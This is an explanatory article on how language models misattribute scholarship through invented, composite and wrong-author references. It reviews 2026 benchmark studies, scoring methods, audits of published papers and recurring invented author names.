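# Why language models misattribute scholarship, and what entity-resolution research says about fixing it

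## What counts as misattributing a piece of scholarship?

Misattribution in scholarship means crediting a work, a finding or an idea to someone who did not produce it. People have always copied references carelessly, and large language models, the text-generating systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, have added to the problem. When asked for references, they sometimes cite works that do not exist, attribute real works to the wrong authors, or merge several papers or several people into one. The scholars concerned may learn of the error late or never. Retraction Watch's *Above and beyond* (2026) describes how Sarah S. Richardson learned of a hallucinated (machine-invented) citation involving her work when the editor of *Disability Studies Quarterly* emailed her.

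A reference is a short description of a published work, made up of fields, usually the title, authors, year, venue (the journal or conference where the work appeared) and DOI. Journal references add a volume, an issue and page numbers. A DOI, or digital object identifier, is a code such as 10.1000/182, with a prefix before the slash and a suffix after it. According to the DOI Foundation's *The Identifier*, a DOI can identify any physical, digital or abstract object. In a reference, it identifies the cited work. The DOI system looks up the code and redirects the reader, most often to a web page.

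Researchers can also have their own code, the ORCID iD, a 16-digit number that they register for free and keep through changes of name, employer and country. ORCID, the nonprofit that issues it, presents it as a way to distinguish researchers who share a name. Like a DOI, an ORCID iD is a persistent identifier, a stable code that does not depend on how names or titles are spelled. Reference lists normally include the DOI but not the ORCID iD, so they identify authors only by name.

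A language model can write a reference from parametric memory, generating it piece by piece from its trained weights without looking anything up. It can also search the web and take the details from the pages it finds. In practice, models mix the two. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, gave three models a search tool, and GPT-5 still skipped the search for about one in eight of the most-cited papers.

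### One reference, three sources

Niimi (2026), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4.1 for recent papers on RFM analysis, a marketing method based on how recently and how often customers bought and how much they spent. The model produced a tidy reference to a paper that does not exist. Niimi matched the reference's parts to three real articles: a 2007 paper by Chitturi, Raghunathan and Mahajan on the emotions that product design evokes, a 2005 paper by Fader, Hardie and Lee on valuing customers, and Webber's 2013 history of direct marketing.

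| Field | What GPT-4.1 wrote | What is real in it |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | Chitturi, P.; Raghunathan, B.; Sciandra, R.; Sikora, J. | The first two surnames, from the 2007 paper |
| Title | RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making | "RFM and CLV: Using", from the 2005 paper |
| Venue | Journal of Direct, Data, and Digital Marketing Practice | The journal, which published Webber's article |
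| Year, volume, issue, pages | 2010, 12(1), 1–10 | Nothing that Niimi could trace |

Someone who checks these fields one at a time will find little wrong. Chitturi and Raghunathan are marketing scholars who have published together. A search for the opening of the title finds a real article on the right subject. The journal exists, and volume 12 is about right for a 2010 article, since Webber's 2013 article is in volume 14. The only visible error is that the initials are given as P. and B., when the scholars' first names are Ravindra and Rajagopal. A reader would have to know those names already to notice, and people also get initials wrong when typing citations.

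Finding no match for a full title is good reason to suspect a citation, but it doesn't prove that the paper is made up. In *Testing Our Foundations*, an audit of reference lists in computing education, Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2026) treated unmatched titles only as candidates for further checking, because a gap in the index or odd formatting can also hide a real paper. A working identifier doesn't prove that a citation is correct, either. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) examines 100 false citations in papers that the machine-learning conference NeurIPS accepted in 2025. One of them has a valid preprint number, but it belongs to a real paper with a different title and different authors.

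So the error is in the combination of fields. *CiteAudit* (2026), a benchmark for software that verifies references, defines a citation as hallucinated if no authoritative source satisfies all its essential fields at once. That test works well for the RFM reference, but it is too coarse for misattribution because it puts a wholly invented paper in the same category as a real paper with the wrong byline.

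### Five different errors

An invented reference cites a work that does not exist. Ansari's clearest example credits "John Smith and Jane Doe" with a 2021 article on avatars in virtual environments, and none of its details match any publication. An invented reference can also name a real person. Denny and colleagues found a 2025 paper whose reference list includes "Novice Programming Mistakes: A Large-Scale Replication Study", a title nobody has published, under the name of Andrew Luxton-Reilly, a computing-education researcher and co-author of their audit. This counts as misattribution even though the cited work does not exist.

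The RFM reference is a composite reference, meaning that its parts come from two or more real works. It is also an invented reference, since no single paper matches it, and many counts will include it as one. The separate name is useful because the parts come from the work of particular people, who can lose credit for it. A reader who half-remembers the "RFM and CLV" article may now credit it to Chitturi and Raghunathan instead of Fader, Hardie and Lee, who wrote it. Rao and Callison-Burch make a similar distinction for individual fields of a reference, with one label for values that have no source and another for values from the wrong real record.

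Other references cite a real work but list the wrong authors or omit authors. The 2025 paper that cites the imaginary replication study also cites *Conversing with Copilot*, a real article on using an AI coding assistant for introductory programming problems. The citation has the right title, but the year is off by one and all three listed authors are wrong. Denny and colleagues found no record of those three people publishing together.

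Missing authors are a milder case. A reference to a brain-imaging study of prose and code writing lists Krueger, Santander, Weimer and Leach, but omits Huang and Liu. This denies two people credit without crediting anyone falsely. Such deletions were by far the most common author error that Denny and colleagues saw, and people make them even without using a model. A mismatch also doesn't always mean that a citing author made a mistake. Of 828 references whose author lists seemed to differ from the publisher's records, the auditors found real author errors in 225. In another 229, the printed paper was correct and the database copy of its reference was wrong, and 188 were acceptable variants.

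A model can also credit a real work to the wrong person when different people publish under the same name, or under the same surname and initials. Suppose that every field in a reference to a physics paper is correct, including the author, "W. Wang", but that when the user asks who this is, the model describes a Wang Wei at another university who has never worked on the subject. There is much less direct evidence of models confusing scholars who share a name than of models inventing references, and findings about one error should not be treated as findings about the other.

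Finally, a model can identify a real work correctly but cite it for something it does not say. In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, Illingworth (2026) recounts asking Claude to summarise an article he had written with Kirsten Jack on poetry workshops about environmental change. The summary credited the article with showing that poetry boosts memory by 27%, but the study was qualitative and did not look at memory. The example is not a pure one, because the summary also had the year wrong. An error about what a source contains is misattribution only if it assigns an idea to the wrong person, as it would have here if a psychologist had really reported the 27% result and the summary had credited it to Illingworth and Jack.

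### Which work, and which person?

Checking an attribution requires deciding what a string of text refers to. Entity resolution is the general name for this task, deciding which records refer to the same thing. According to *LEAD* (Tuccari, Giammei and colleagues, 2025), it is most needed when data come from several sources and have no reliable unique identifiers. Record linkage is entity resolution between records, usually by comparing them field by field. Author name disambiguation applies it to people, grouping papers by the person who wrote them. Applying these methods to a reference means deciding which work it cites and which person each name refers to.

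The answers can be wrong in two ways. A false merge treats different people or works as one, and a false split treats one person or work as two or more. False splits of works are easy to make because a paper often circulates in several versions. Rao and Callison-Burch sampled 250 quantum computing papers and found that 112 had both a journal version and a preprint, with legitimately different years and venues. They therefore accepted a reference to either version as correct. A checker with only the journal version on record would wrongly mark a reference to the preprint as an error.

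Name variants are different written forms of one person's name: a full first name in one paper and an initial in the next, a new surname after marriage, or another spelling in another alphabet. Variants lead to false splits, and namesakes lead to false merges. Some naming systems make false merges much more likely. More than half of Korea's population share five surnames, according to *Everything you ever wanted know about ORCID*, an introduction to the identifier. In *Bridging the Language Gap in Scholarly Data I*, She, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out that "Wang Wei" in Latin letters can stand for 王伟, 王威 or 王维, three different Chinese names. When they converted the author names on 65,241 Chinese physics papers into Latin letters, the number of distinct names fell from 81,177 to 68,601, a loss of about 15 percent from the conversion alone.

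Language models can make the same mistake when asked to sort authors. *Beyond coauthorship* (2026), a study of collaboration in transportation research, gave two Claude models 372 pairs of author records that shared a surname and a first initial, along with publication venues, sample titles and the co-authors each pair had in common. Both models answered "same person" with high confidence on seven pairs. Six were true name variants, but the seventh was a false merge of Jeongheon Kim and Jaeik Kim, who worked in the same laboratory circle. The models apparently gave more weight to the shared colleagues than to the different given names. Because this is one error, in a task where the models had evidence in front of them, we can infer little from it about how often a model confuses two researchers with the same surname when writing a reference from memory.

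A reference can clearly identify the authors or the work without identifying both. Ansari describes a citation that lists nine power-systems researchers who did publish a paper together in 2020, but gives the wrong title, volume, issue and page numbers. In a reference to *Conversing with Copilot*, the title identifies one article, but the names belong to other people, or perhaps to nobody. Denny and colleagues thought one of the names, "Stuart MacNeil", looked like a garbled version of a well-known colleague's name. Comparing titles cannot settle whether it is a bad variant of a real name or the name of a person who does not exist.

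Automatic checkers tend to put most of their effort into identifying the work, for the sensible reason that titles are more distinctive than names. Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, use a formula that shows the consequence. Their program compares each generated reference with records from two scholarly databases and computes

$$s = 0.60\,t + 0.20\,a + 0.15\,y + 0.05\,v,$$

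where *t* is the similarity of the titles, *a* the overlap between the authors' surnames, *y* the agreement of the years and *v* the similarity of the venues, each running from 0 to 1. A score of 0.85 or more counts as an existing work, and a score below 0.60 counts as fabricated. The program leaves anything in between unresolved.

Zhao and colleagues built a tool to find out whether cited works exist. In its scoring, a reference to a real paper with the right title, year and venue but every author wrong gets 0.80, just short of acceptance. If half the surnames are right, and overlap means the share of surnames that match, the score rises to 0.90 and the program accepts the reference, although half of the credit goes to the wrong people. This is not a fault in a tool meant to check existence, but the formula compares authors' surnames without checking who the authors are. The right paper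 under "Wang, W." scores a perfect 1, whichever Wang Wei the reader credits.

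## How often do models get references wrong, and which parts?

Even when the user names the paper and the model can search the web, only about half of the references are entirely right. Rao and Callison-Burch measured this on 931 papers in artificial intelligence, medicine, materials science and quantum computing. For each paper, they asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash for an entry in BibTeX, a format many scientists use to store references. The prompt gave the title and first author, much as a researcher would, but not the year, venue or DOI. This produced 2,793 entries, each with up to nine fields to score.

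They gave every field one of six labels: correct, partially correct, missing, fabricated (the value has no source), substituted (the value comes from a different real record, such as *Physical Review A* for a paper in *Physical Review Letters*) or not applicable (such as the volume number of a preprint). Simple matching rules settled 94% of the fields, and a smaller language model classified the rest. A human annotator rechecked a sample of the model's classifications and agreed with 80% of that sample.

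Of the 23,103 fields that applied, 83.6% were correct, 10.1% missing, 3.5% partially correct, 1.8% fabricated and 1.0% substituted. So the commonest mistake was to leave something out, often an issue number or a DOI. Only 50.9% of entries had every field right. That looks poor next to 83.6%, but an entry has about 8.3 scorable fields on average, and if errors struck fields independently, the share of perfect entries would be lower still:

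$$0.836^{8.3} \approx 0.23.$$

The models make many errors on some papers and almost none on others, and the biggest factor is how well known the paper is. The popular papers in the benchmark were among the most cited of 2010–2022. The recent ones appeared in 2025 or 2026, mostly after the models' training data ended. Older papers with few citations fell in between, with 82.0% of fields correct. The table gives the percentage of correct values, pooled over the three models.

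| Field | All papers | Popular | Recent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors (first author's surname only) | 91.1 | 97.3 | 79.8 |
| Entry type (article, conference paper and so on) | 91.1 | 99.4 | 72.4 |
| Year | 88.3 | 98.7 | 67.0 |
| Venue | 87.6 | 97.4 | 67.0 |
| Volume | 83.3 | 89.8 | 57.2 |
| Title | 80.6 | 90.6 | 71.6 |
| Pages | 77.5 | 93.2 | 41.4 |
| DOI | 75.5 | 90.0 | 52.2 |
| Issue number | 72.0 | 74.1 | 59.3 |
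| All fields | 83.6 | 92.7 | 65.0 |

Rao and Callison-Burch think the gap between popular and recent papers suggests that models rely on parametric memory even when they search. That is probably part of the explanation, but patchy search results matter too. GPT-5 has a reported knowledge cutoff of October 2024, so it is very unlikely to have memorised papers from 2025 or 2026, but its accuracy on AI papers still fell from 59.7% for 2025 to 34.6% for 2026. Rao and Callison-Burch attribute this drop to slow indexing. The pooled figure for recent papers also combines models with very different accuracy: Gemini 3 Flash got 83.4% of fields right, GPT-5 56.9% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 54.7%.

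### Why authors look reliable in one test and hopeless in another

Authors share first place in the table above, but Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*. To prepare for experiments on models' neurons, they asked nine open models (whose weights anyone can download) for references on 50 computer science topics, in lists of 5, 10 or 15 and in eight citation styles. The models had no search, so all roughly 108,000 references came from parametric memory. The researchers compared each reference with OpenAlex, a free index of scholarly works, and had GPT-5.4-mini look up the doubtful cases on the web.

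When the models wrote lists of 15 references, author accuracy ranged from 3.4% to 13.3%. Titles were right in 11% to 40% of references and years in 22% to 41%. Authors were the least accurate part for every model at every list length. Citation style made no measurable difference to accuracy, but list length did. In lists of five, author accuracy was between 8% and 20%, and the first two references in a list were more accurate than the rest.

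Most of the differences between the two studies bias the comparison in the same direction. Rao and Callison-Burch put the first author's name in the prompt and then counted the author field as correct if the first author's surname was right, so a model could pass by copying the name back. When they required every surname to match, accuracy fell from 90.7% to 79.6%, and 310 entries that had passed now failed. In a third of these, the model had shortened the author list. In another 27%, the names were right but written differently, for instance with an accent encoded another way. The remaining 40%, about 124 entries, named people who had not written the paper.

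The matching rule therefore explains about 11 points of the gap, leaving more than 60. Search must account for some of the rest, as must differences between the models, since Chen and colleagues tested fairly small ones. The two studies also calculate their percentages on different kinds of references. Rao and Callison-Burch always had a real paper to compare with. Chen and colleagues let the model choose the work, so it could invent a paper, which has no true author list to match. Titles were right in at most 40% of their references, which limited how high author accuracy could be.

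Chen and colleagues do not state how many names had to match for an author field to count as correct. They mention first-author overlap only as a way to pick the most likely OpenAlex record. Unfortunately, the matching rule matters a great deal for the author field.

Better evidence comes from Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who state their scoring rules in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*. They took 69 biomedical passages, removed one reference from each, and asked each model to supply it. The models came from eight developers, were released between March 2023 and May 2026, and had no web search. A reference counted as verifiable if its title matched a real paper and its DOI or PubMed number led to that paper. An author list counted as correct only if every name given matched the real author in that position by surname and first initial,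 so a list cut short with "et al." could still pass.

Of the 7,581 verifiable references, 97.1% had the right journal and 95.8% the right year, but only 51.7% of those that named individual authors had the authors right. In the failures that Topaz and colleagues describe, the model typically got the first author right and invented the other names it listed. Smaller errors would also lower the score, especially for long lists, because one wrong name made the whole list wrong. With six authors and a 90% chance of getting each one right, the full list would be right only 53% of the time.

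This explains much of the conflict. Models often recall the first author and make up the rest, so a reference can pass a test that checks only the first surname but fail one that checks the whole list. Chen and colleagues therefore probably required more than the first surname. The stricter test is the relevant one for misattribution, because these references cite a real paper but give part of the credit to people who had nothing to do with it.

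Models with similar shares of verifiable references can differ widely in how often they name the right authors. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced nearly the same share of verifiable references, 77.6% and 76.6%. Within those references, Opus 4.6 named the right authors in 78.7% and Sonnet 4.5 in 28.7%, a difference that would be missed by checking only whether the papers existed.

### When the whole record is wrong

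A model can also get a reference wrong by taking its details from a different paper. Rao and Callison-Burch looked for this by checking which errors occur together. When the author field was wrong, the title was also wrong in 71% of cases, the year in 74% and the venue in 77%. But when the title was wrong, the authors were wrong in only 33% of cases, because many title errors are minor differences in formatting.

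They call the fields that fail together "identity fields" because those fields jointly identify a single paper. Their introduction lists them as author, title and venue, but their analysis lists author, year and venue, which fits the numbers better.

If a model copies a different paper's record, all of these fields change at once, and the other paper's authors get the credit. An isolated error, such as a wrong page range, makes the paper harder to find but still credits the right people. Whole-record swaps are more harmful, but they were rare. Of the 1,372 entries with at least one error, 895 had only one or two bad fields. Only 14 had three or more fields from another record, and 11 of those involved medicine or little-cited papers.

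That leaves 463 entries with three or more errors but no clear swap. Missing values probably explain many of them. In 23 cases the program found no readable BibTeX entry in the model's output, so it counted every field as missing. Those cases alone outnumber the swaps. On these counts, entries with several errors usually don't describe the wrong paper, though the errors are a reason to suspect it.

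Checking author, venue and year may well be enough to catch a swap, as Rao and Callison-Burch suggest. But it would miss most of the faulty author lists that Topaz and colleagues found, which had the right first author, journal and year, unless the checker reads every name.

### Rates of invented references

Larger surveys have mostly checked whether the cited work exists. For *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models released between December 2024 and September 2025 for references in 40 areas of computer science. The share of references that matched no real title ranged from 14.2% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 94.9% for Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B, and was 50.9% for GPT-5. The rate also varied widely by subject and by the date on the reference. Averaged over the models, it was 28.8% for computation and language and 80.2% for digital libraries. It was 27.6% for references dated 2000 and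 98.75% for those dated 2025.

Xu and colleagues ran the test with and without online search and found no consistent effect. But they turned on search together with an instruction to reason step by step, so the comparison cannot separate the two. Some of the worst results were also linked to the prompt. In the field of artificial intelligence, every reference from Grok 4 Fast was invalid, and manual checks indicated that most were composites of example papers the researchers had included in the prompt.

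*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) audited ten small and mid-sized models without search, in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and language technology. The share of references that were invented ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Naser traces this research back to Walters and Wilder (2023), who found that GPT-3.5 had invented 55% of its references and GPT-4 had invented 18%.

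Many of the references that Naser's headline figures count as hallucinated are real papers with faulty details. His program gives each reference up to 60 points for the title, 20 for the authors and 20 for the year, and counts anything below 80 as hallucinated. If the pass mark drops to 65, the range of hallucination rates shrinks to between 9.3% and 23.8%, and Haiku 4.5 falls from 56.8% to 22.8%. A model with web search checked 75 references in the disputed band and judged 71 to be real.

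The audit's headline rates are probably too low for references that models write freely from memory. When Naser asked for recent papers, 74.1% of the references failed, and when he asked for foundational ones, 55.0% did. The overall rate across the ten models was 41.7%, lower than both, so the total must include other references. These presumably came from prompts in which the models picked papers from a list that Naser supplied.

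Naser also reports that no model produced formal citations without a request, and concludes that the request causes the fabrication. But his control prompt told the models not to cite specific papers, so the result shows that they followed that instruction and leaves open what they would do with no instruction about citations.

DeepSeek-V3.1 appears in three of these studies, and its results suggest how much the set-up matters. Its failure rate was 14.2% in *GhostCite* and 28.9% in Naser's audit, or 14.0% with the lower pass mark. In the biomedical test, where it had to fill a specific gap in a passage, only 45.4% of its answers were verifiable. When any paper on a topic will do, a model can stick to famous ones, so the biomedical figure is a more realistic guide for a writer who needs support for a specific sentence.

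The surveys that checked only whether cited works exist cannot show how often models give real works the wrong authors. The next table shows what each study required of an author list, and whether a reference to a real paper would pass if it had the right first author but invented co-authors.

| Study | What the author list had to satisfy | Would the reference pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Rao and Callison-Burch, main scoring | First author's surname | Yes |
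| Rao and Callison-Burch, stricter scoring | All surnames | No |
| Topaz and colleagues | Every listed name, in order, by surname and first initial | No |
| Chen and colleagues | Not stated | Unclear |
| Xu and colleagues | Nothing, since only the title counts | Yes |
| Naser | Nothing, if the title and year are right | Yes |

Since these rules compare names only as text, the studies provide no estimate of how often models confuse namesakes.

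### The newest models

No one seems to have published a test of references from GPT-6, Gemini 4 or Claude Fable, the leading models of late 2026. The error rates above are for models from 2025 and the first half of 2026, and some older ones, so they may overstate how often the current models get references wrong.

Later releases have generally done better. In Topaz and colleagues' test, the five models released in 2026 fabricated 35.3% of their answers, compared with 55.4% for all 26 models. They got every field right in 31.8% of answers, compared with 14.9%. Part of the improvement comes from models declining to answer. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate, 10.2%, but it declined 52.1% of the requests, and 21.3% of the references it did supply were fabricated. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest share of completely correct answers, 54.6%.

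More computation also makes references more accurate. Mobini, Algaba and Ginis (2026), in *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5*, gave GPT-5.5 the abstracts and details of 1,000 journal papers and asked for 20 relevant references for each, without letting it search. They ran the test at low and high reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much work the model does before it answers. They matched 78.3% of the references to a real paper at low effort and 84.8% at high effort. The share with fully correct details rose from 61.5% to 71.7%.

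The standard for "fully correct" is lenient about authors here. To count as verified, a reference needed a nearly identical title, the right surname for the first author, and an author list at least 50% similar to the real one by a measure that tolerates extra names. The check on details used the same 50% threshold. Topaz and colleagues also tested GPT-5.5, using their stricter rule. A similar share of its references, 75.8%, could be verified, but only 68.4% of those had the right authors, and 48.1% of all its answers were right in every field. The tasks differ, so the two sets of figures aren't exactly comparable, but the first set alone makes GPT-5.5 look better at assigning credit than it is.

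Invented references can become rare when models can search. Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, asked five AI tools to find articles that mention the "Spanish plume", a weather pattern linked to severe storms in western Europe. The tools ran on Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the searches took place in late July and early August 2026. The tools named 120 articles in total, counting repeats, and all of them exist, but two of the search reports listed real articles under wrong titles. The researchers matched results by DOI and title, so they did not test whether author names were correct, and 120 references on one narrow topic is a small sample.

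Chatbots asked for medical studies made few citation errors in *Do AI chatbots find what experts would?* (2026). A detail such as the lead author or the year was wrong in 5.9% of Claude's citations, 1.5% of ChatGPT's and 0.2% of Gemini's. Only 23 of more than 7,600 citations matched no real publication, all of them from Claude.

Models can credit the wrong people even when they are given the papers. Al Kalbani and colleagues also gave three tools the full text of 102 articles and asked each for a synthesis. One of the tools, Google's NotebookLM, included only two direct quotations. It attributed one to an article by Fery and Faranda, with a page number that the article does not have. The sentence actually comes from a referee's comments on their manuscript.

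## How much of this has entered published papers, and who receives the credit?

Authors can correct or delete the references a model gives them, so a model's error rate does not measure how many bad references are published. The largest audit of reference lists covered 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four archives. Three of these, arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, host preprints, which are papers posted without waiting for peer review. The fourth, PubMed Central, is a free library of biomedical articles. The audit's main result was an estimate that 146,932 references in 2025 alone pointed to works that do not exist, according to a guide for researchers by Aaron Tay, head of data services at Singapore Management University's library.

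The auditors did not find these references one by one. They looked up the title of each reference and recorded the share of titles with no match. Some titles have always failed to match, because of typing errors and gaps in the indexes. The auditors took the unmatched share from before 2023, when few researchers used language models, as the normal level and counted the excess as invented. They used a regression, but the idea comes down to a subtraction:

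$$\text{invented references in 2025} \approx N\,(u_{2025} - u_0),$$

where *N* is the number of references in that year's papers, $u_{2025}$ the share of titles with no match, and $u_0$ the share before 2023. To take made-up numbers, if 2.0% of titles used to have no match and 2.4% have none now, a set of ten million references contains about 40,000 inventions. The calculation does not show which of the 240,000 unmatched references they are.

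Ordinary mistakes cancel out as long as their rate stays the same. But any other change that made titles harder to match, such as citing more software or very new preprints, would also count as invention. Language models are the most likely explanation because the estimated rate was higher in the arXiv subfields where researchers seemed to use them more (a correlation of 0.44), and papers whose wording showed stronger signs of AI writing had more invented references.

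The total leaves out real works cited with the wrong authors, because their titles match. The number omitted could be large, since models often gave real papers the wrong co-authors in Topaz and colleagues' biomedical test.

Moderation and peer review seem to remove few invented references from the papers they let through. The auditors report that 78.8% of the invented references in arXiv submissions got past the site's moderators, and that 85.3% of those in preprints remained in the published journal version. Joe Shockman, who runs the reference-checking company Grounded AI, gave a more encouraging comparison to Naddaf and Quill (2026) for their *Nature* feature, *The Growing Problem of Hallucinated Citations*. He said the company's tool flags roughly ten times as many problem citations in submitted manuscripts as in published work.

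Both results can be true because Shockman's comparison includes manuscripts that journals rejected, perhaps for other reasons, while the 85.3% comes from papers that were accepted. A journal may reject many papers with invented references and still fail to remove such references from the papers it accepts.

### Biomedical papers

In a letter to *The Lancet*, a team led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University tried to identify each false reference individually. The sample was 2,471,758 open-access papers from PubMed Central, dated from January 2023 to 18 February 2026, with 125.6 million references (HealthDay, 2026). The team checked the 97.1 million references that had a PubMed number, the index's code for a paper, and left out the other 23%. They then used an AI model to help separate invented references from harmless differences such as shortened titles, according to Retraction Watch's *One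 in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026).

The team found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. In 2023, one paper in 2,828 had at least one fabricated reference. This rose to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026, about a tenfold increase since 2023. The twelvefold rise cited in news reports is in the number of fabricated references per 10,000 papers, which went from about 4 in 2023 to 51.3 in the last quarter of 2025.

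These rates are far below those in the larger audit. The *Lancet* team checked an average of about 39 references per paper, so 51.3 fabrications per 10,000 papers is about 0.013% of references. In the larger audit, the rate was 0.11% to 0.24% for most PubMed Central journals, at least eight times as high.

Requiring a PubMed number probably explains much of the gap. These numbers belong to papers in the index, so an invented reference will often have none. The *Lancet* team could count an invention only if it came with a number, presumably one belonging to another paper. *Practical Neurology* adds that the team estimated how many of the flagged references were fabricated, but not how many fabricated references the software missed. The *Lancet* figures are therefore best read as a minimum, and their steep rise is more informative than their level.

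### Computer science conferences

Conference papers in computer science have higher rates. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) examined 17,842 papers from the 2024 and 2025 meetings of ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, the main conferences on computational linguistics. They searched four databases for the title of each reference that mentioned arXiv or one of these conferences, and flagged titles that had no match at least 90% similar. They then manually checked the 2,950 papers with flagged titles, stopping at the first false reference in each.

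The researchers found false references in 20 papers from 2024 and 275 from 2025, or 0.28% and 2.59% of the papers from those years. At EMNLP 2025, the latest of the six meetings, the share was 3.7%. The true figures must be higher, since the researchers mostly left out references to other journals and conferences. They counted a reference as false if the paper did not exist, or if it was recognisable but at least two details, such as the authors and the venue, matched no reliable source.

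People made plenty of citation errors before language models. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research ethics at Northwestern University, told Naddaf and Quill that these were typically misspelled names or a wrong year, journal or DOI. In *The Case of the Mysterious Citations*, Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo (2026) tested whether the worst errors are new by comparing the 2021 and 2025 proceedings of four conferences on high-performance computing. Misspelled, missing and extra authors were frequent in both years. But the researchers found no made-up titles in the 2021 proceedings, and no references in which more than half of the listed authors were wrong.

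In 2025 they found both kinds at all four conferences. Thirteen of 353 papers contained 38 references whose titles did not exist, including some that reworded a real title. Fifteen papers contained 46 references with mostly wrong authors. At most 38 of those 46 cite invented works, so at least eight credit a real work mainly to people who did not write it. This is a small number from one field, but it is direct evidence of an error that the big audits don't cover.

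The 100 false citations that Ansari analyzed from NeurIPS 2025 papers include the same error. One cites *MuSR*, a real paper on testing how well models reason, but omits two of its authors and wrongly adds Kyle Richardson. The 100 citations came from 53 of the 4,841 papers that GPTZero, a company that sells AI-detection software, had scanned. Working alone, Ansari classed 66 as entirely invented and 27 as mixtures of real and false details. His finding that every citation failed in more than one way is not very informative, because his method required two labels for each.

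The only estimate for all of scholarship is rough. Naddaf and Quill had Grounded AI scan more than 4,000 publications from 2025, drawn at random from five large publishers, and then checked the 100 most suspicious by hand. They found that 65 had at least one reference to a work that did not seem to exist. If the rate for the whole sample held across the seven million or so scholarly publications of 2025, more than 110,000 would be affected. The estimate is too low for those five publishers because only 100 publications were checked by hand, and smaller publishers with less money for screening may have a higher rate.

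| Source | Papers checked | Share with a false reference | Does the count include real works with wrong authors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Lancet* letter | Biomedical papers from 2025 | 0.2% | No |
| Ansari | 4,841 from NeurIPS 2025 | 1.1% | Some |
| Naddaf and Quill | Over 4,000 from five publishers, 2025 | About 1.6% | No |
| Sakai and colleagues | 10,606 from three conferences, 2025 | 2.6% | Only if another detail is also wrong |
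| Bienz and colleagues | 353 from four conferences, 2025 | 3.7% | Counted separately |

Most affected papers have only one or two false references. That was true of 49 of the 53 NeurIPS papers, and the 111-million-reference audit also found bad references spread thinly over many papers. This suggests that most of these authors compiled most of their references in the usual way and used a model to fill gaps. The low overall rates are consistent with this. If a model invents a fifth of the references it writes from memory, a published rate of 0.2% would mean that only about 1% of references came from a model and went unchecked.

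### Who receives the credit

Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist at the University of Toulouse who studies fabricated papers, learned from a Google Scholar alert that the *International Dental Journal* had cited him. He told Naddaf and Quill that he did not recognise the reference. Its title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021, but it listed the journal as *Nature*, and its DOI did not lead to the preprint. Google Scholar had still linked the citation to one of his publications.

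Cabanac is well known in his field, and the audit of 111 million references suggests that this is typical of real people named in invented references. Authors in these references were 22.2% less likely to match a real author profile than authors in comparable real references, but those who did match had 68.8% more publications. They also had more citations and were more likely to have male names. Many names in invented references therefore belong to nobody, and the credit that reaches real people goes disproportionately to those who already have a lot, probably because models see their names more often in training.

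These comparisons depend on matching each name to the right person. Merging several researchers called Wei Wang into one profile would credit that profile with all their publications. A model that makes up common names would then seem to favour prolific authors. Such merges also affect the real references used for comparison, but the errors cancel out only if common names are equally frequent in both groups. Merged profiles could therefore account for part of the 68.8%.

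The gender result needs even more caution because it is based on names alone. Initials don't indicate gender, and many Chinese names no longer do when written in Latin letters. The safest reading is that invented references contain more recognisably male names than real references do.

Real references in the same papers showed much the same biases. Models may also favor famous authors when they suggest real papers, or the citing authors may have favored them anyway, in which case the citing authors' habits explain part of the difference.

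### Names that models make up

Some made-up names recur so often that they can help to identify the model behind a text. When such a name appears as the author of a paper, it is a ghost name. For *The Ghost Couple*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) asked versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini to invent experts, using sets of 30 prompts. Claude Sonnet 4, from May 2025, used Elena Vasquez in about two-thirds of its answers. When the prompt called for two people, it paired her with Marcus Chen 23% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash used Aris Thorne in 93% of answers and paired him with Lena Petrova in 37% of the answers about pairs. GPT models favoured Elara Voss, in up to 23% of answers, but did not regularly pair her with anyone.

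Later Claude models used the name Elena Vasquez less often, in 6% to 30% of answers. Brzozowski and Chung think the developer suppressed the name on purpose, but ordinary changes in training could have had the same effect. Each percentage is based on 30 prompts, so its margin of error is up to 18 points. Because the prompts asked for fictional people, the results do not show that a model would put the name in a reference when a user asks for a real paper.

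The name has nevertheless reached scholarly databases. Brzozowski and Chung searched Zenodo, a repository run by the physics laboratory CERN, for two journal titles they had seen on papers by ghost authors: *Journal of Functional Materials* and *Journal of Computer Engineering*. They found 1,655 suspect records. Crossref, a large registry of scholarly publications, lists neither journal, although both titles have websites that offer PDFs. Every record has a real DOI because Zenodo issues one for each upload. Elena Vasquez is the most frequent author, with 77 records, although the researchers had not searched for her name.

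The records give publication dates between 2020 and 2023, but DataCite, the agency that registers Zenodo's DOIs, logged almost all of them in March and April 2026. Brzozowski and Chung call this proof of backdating. The gap alone doesn't prove it, since a researcher can properly upload a 2021 article in 2026 and give its original date, but no genuine journal had published these articles. The pace of about 25 uploads a day for two months also suggests automation.

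The label "ghost-authored", which Brzozowski and Chung give to all 1,655 records, fits the set only loosely, because Elena Vasquez was the only one of the most frequent authors whose name had also come up in their tests of models. There are also real people called Elena Vasquez, so an index that sorts authors by name alone could credit these papers to a real researcher. That had not happened in Semantic Scholar, a large academic search engine, which had indexed none of the records by May 2026. The records cite real papers, but those citations did not yet appear in the papers' "cited by" lists.

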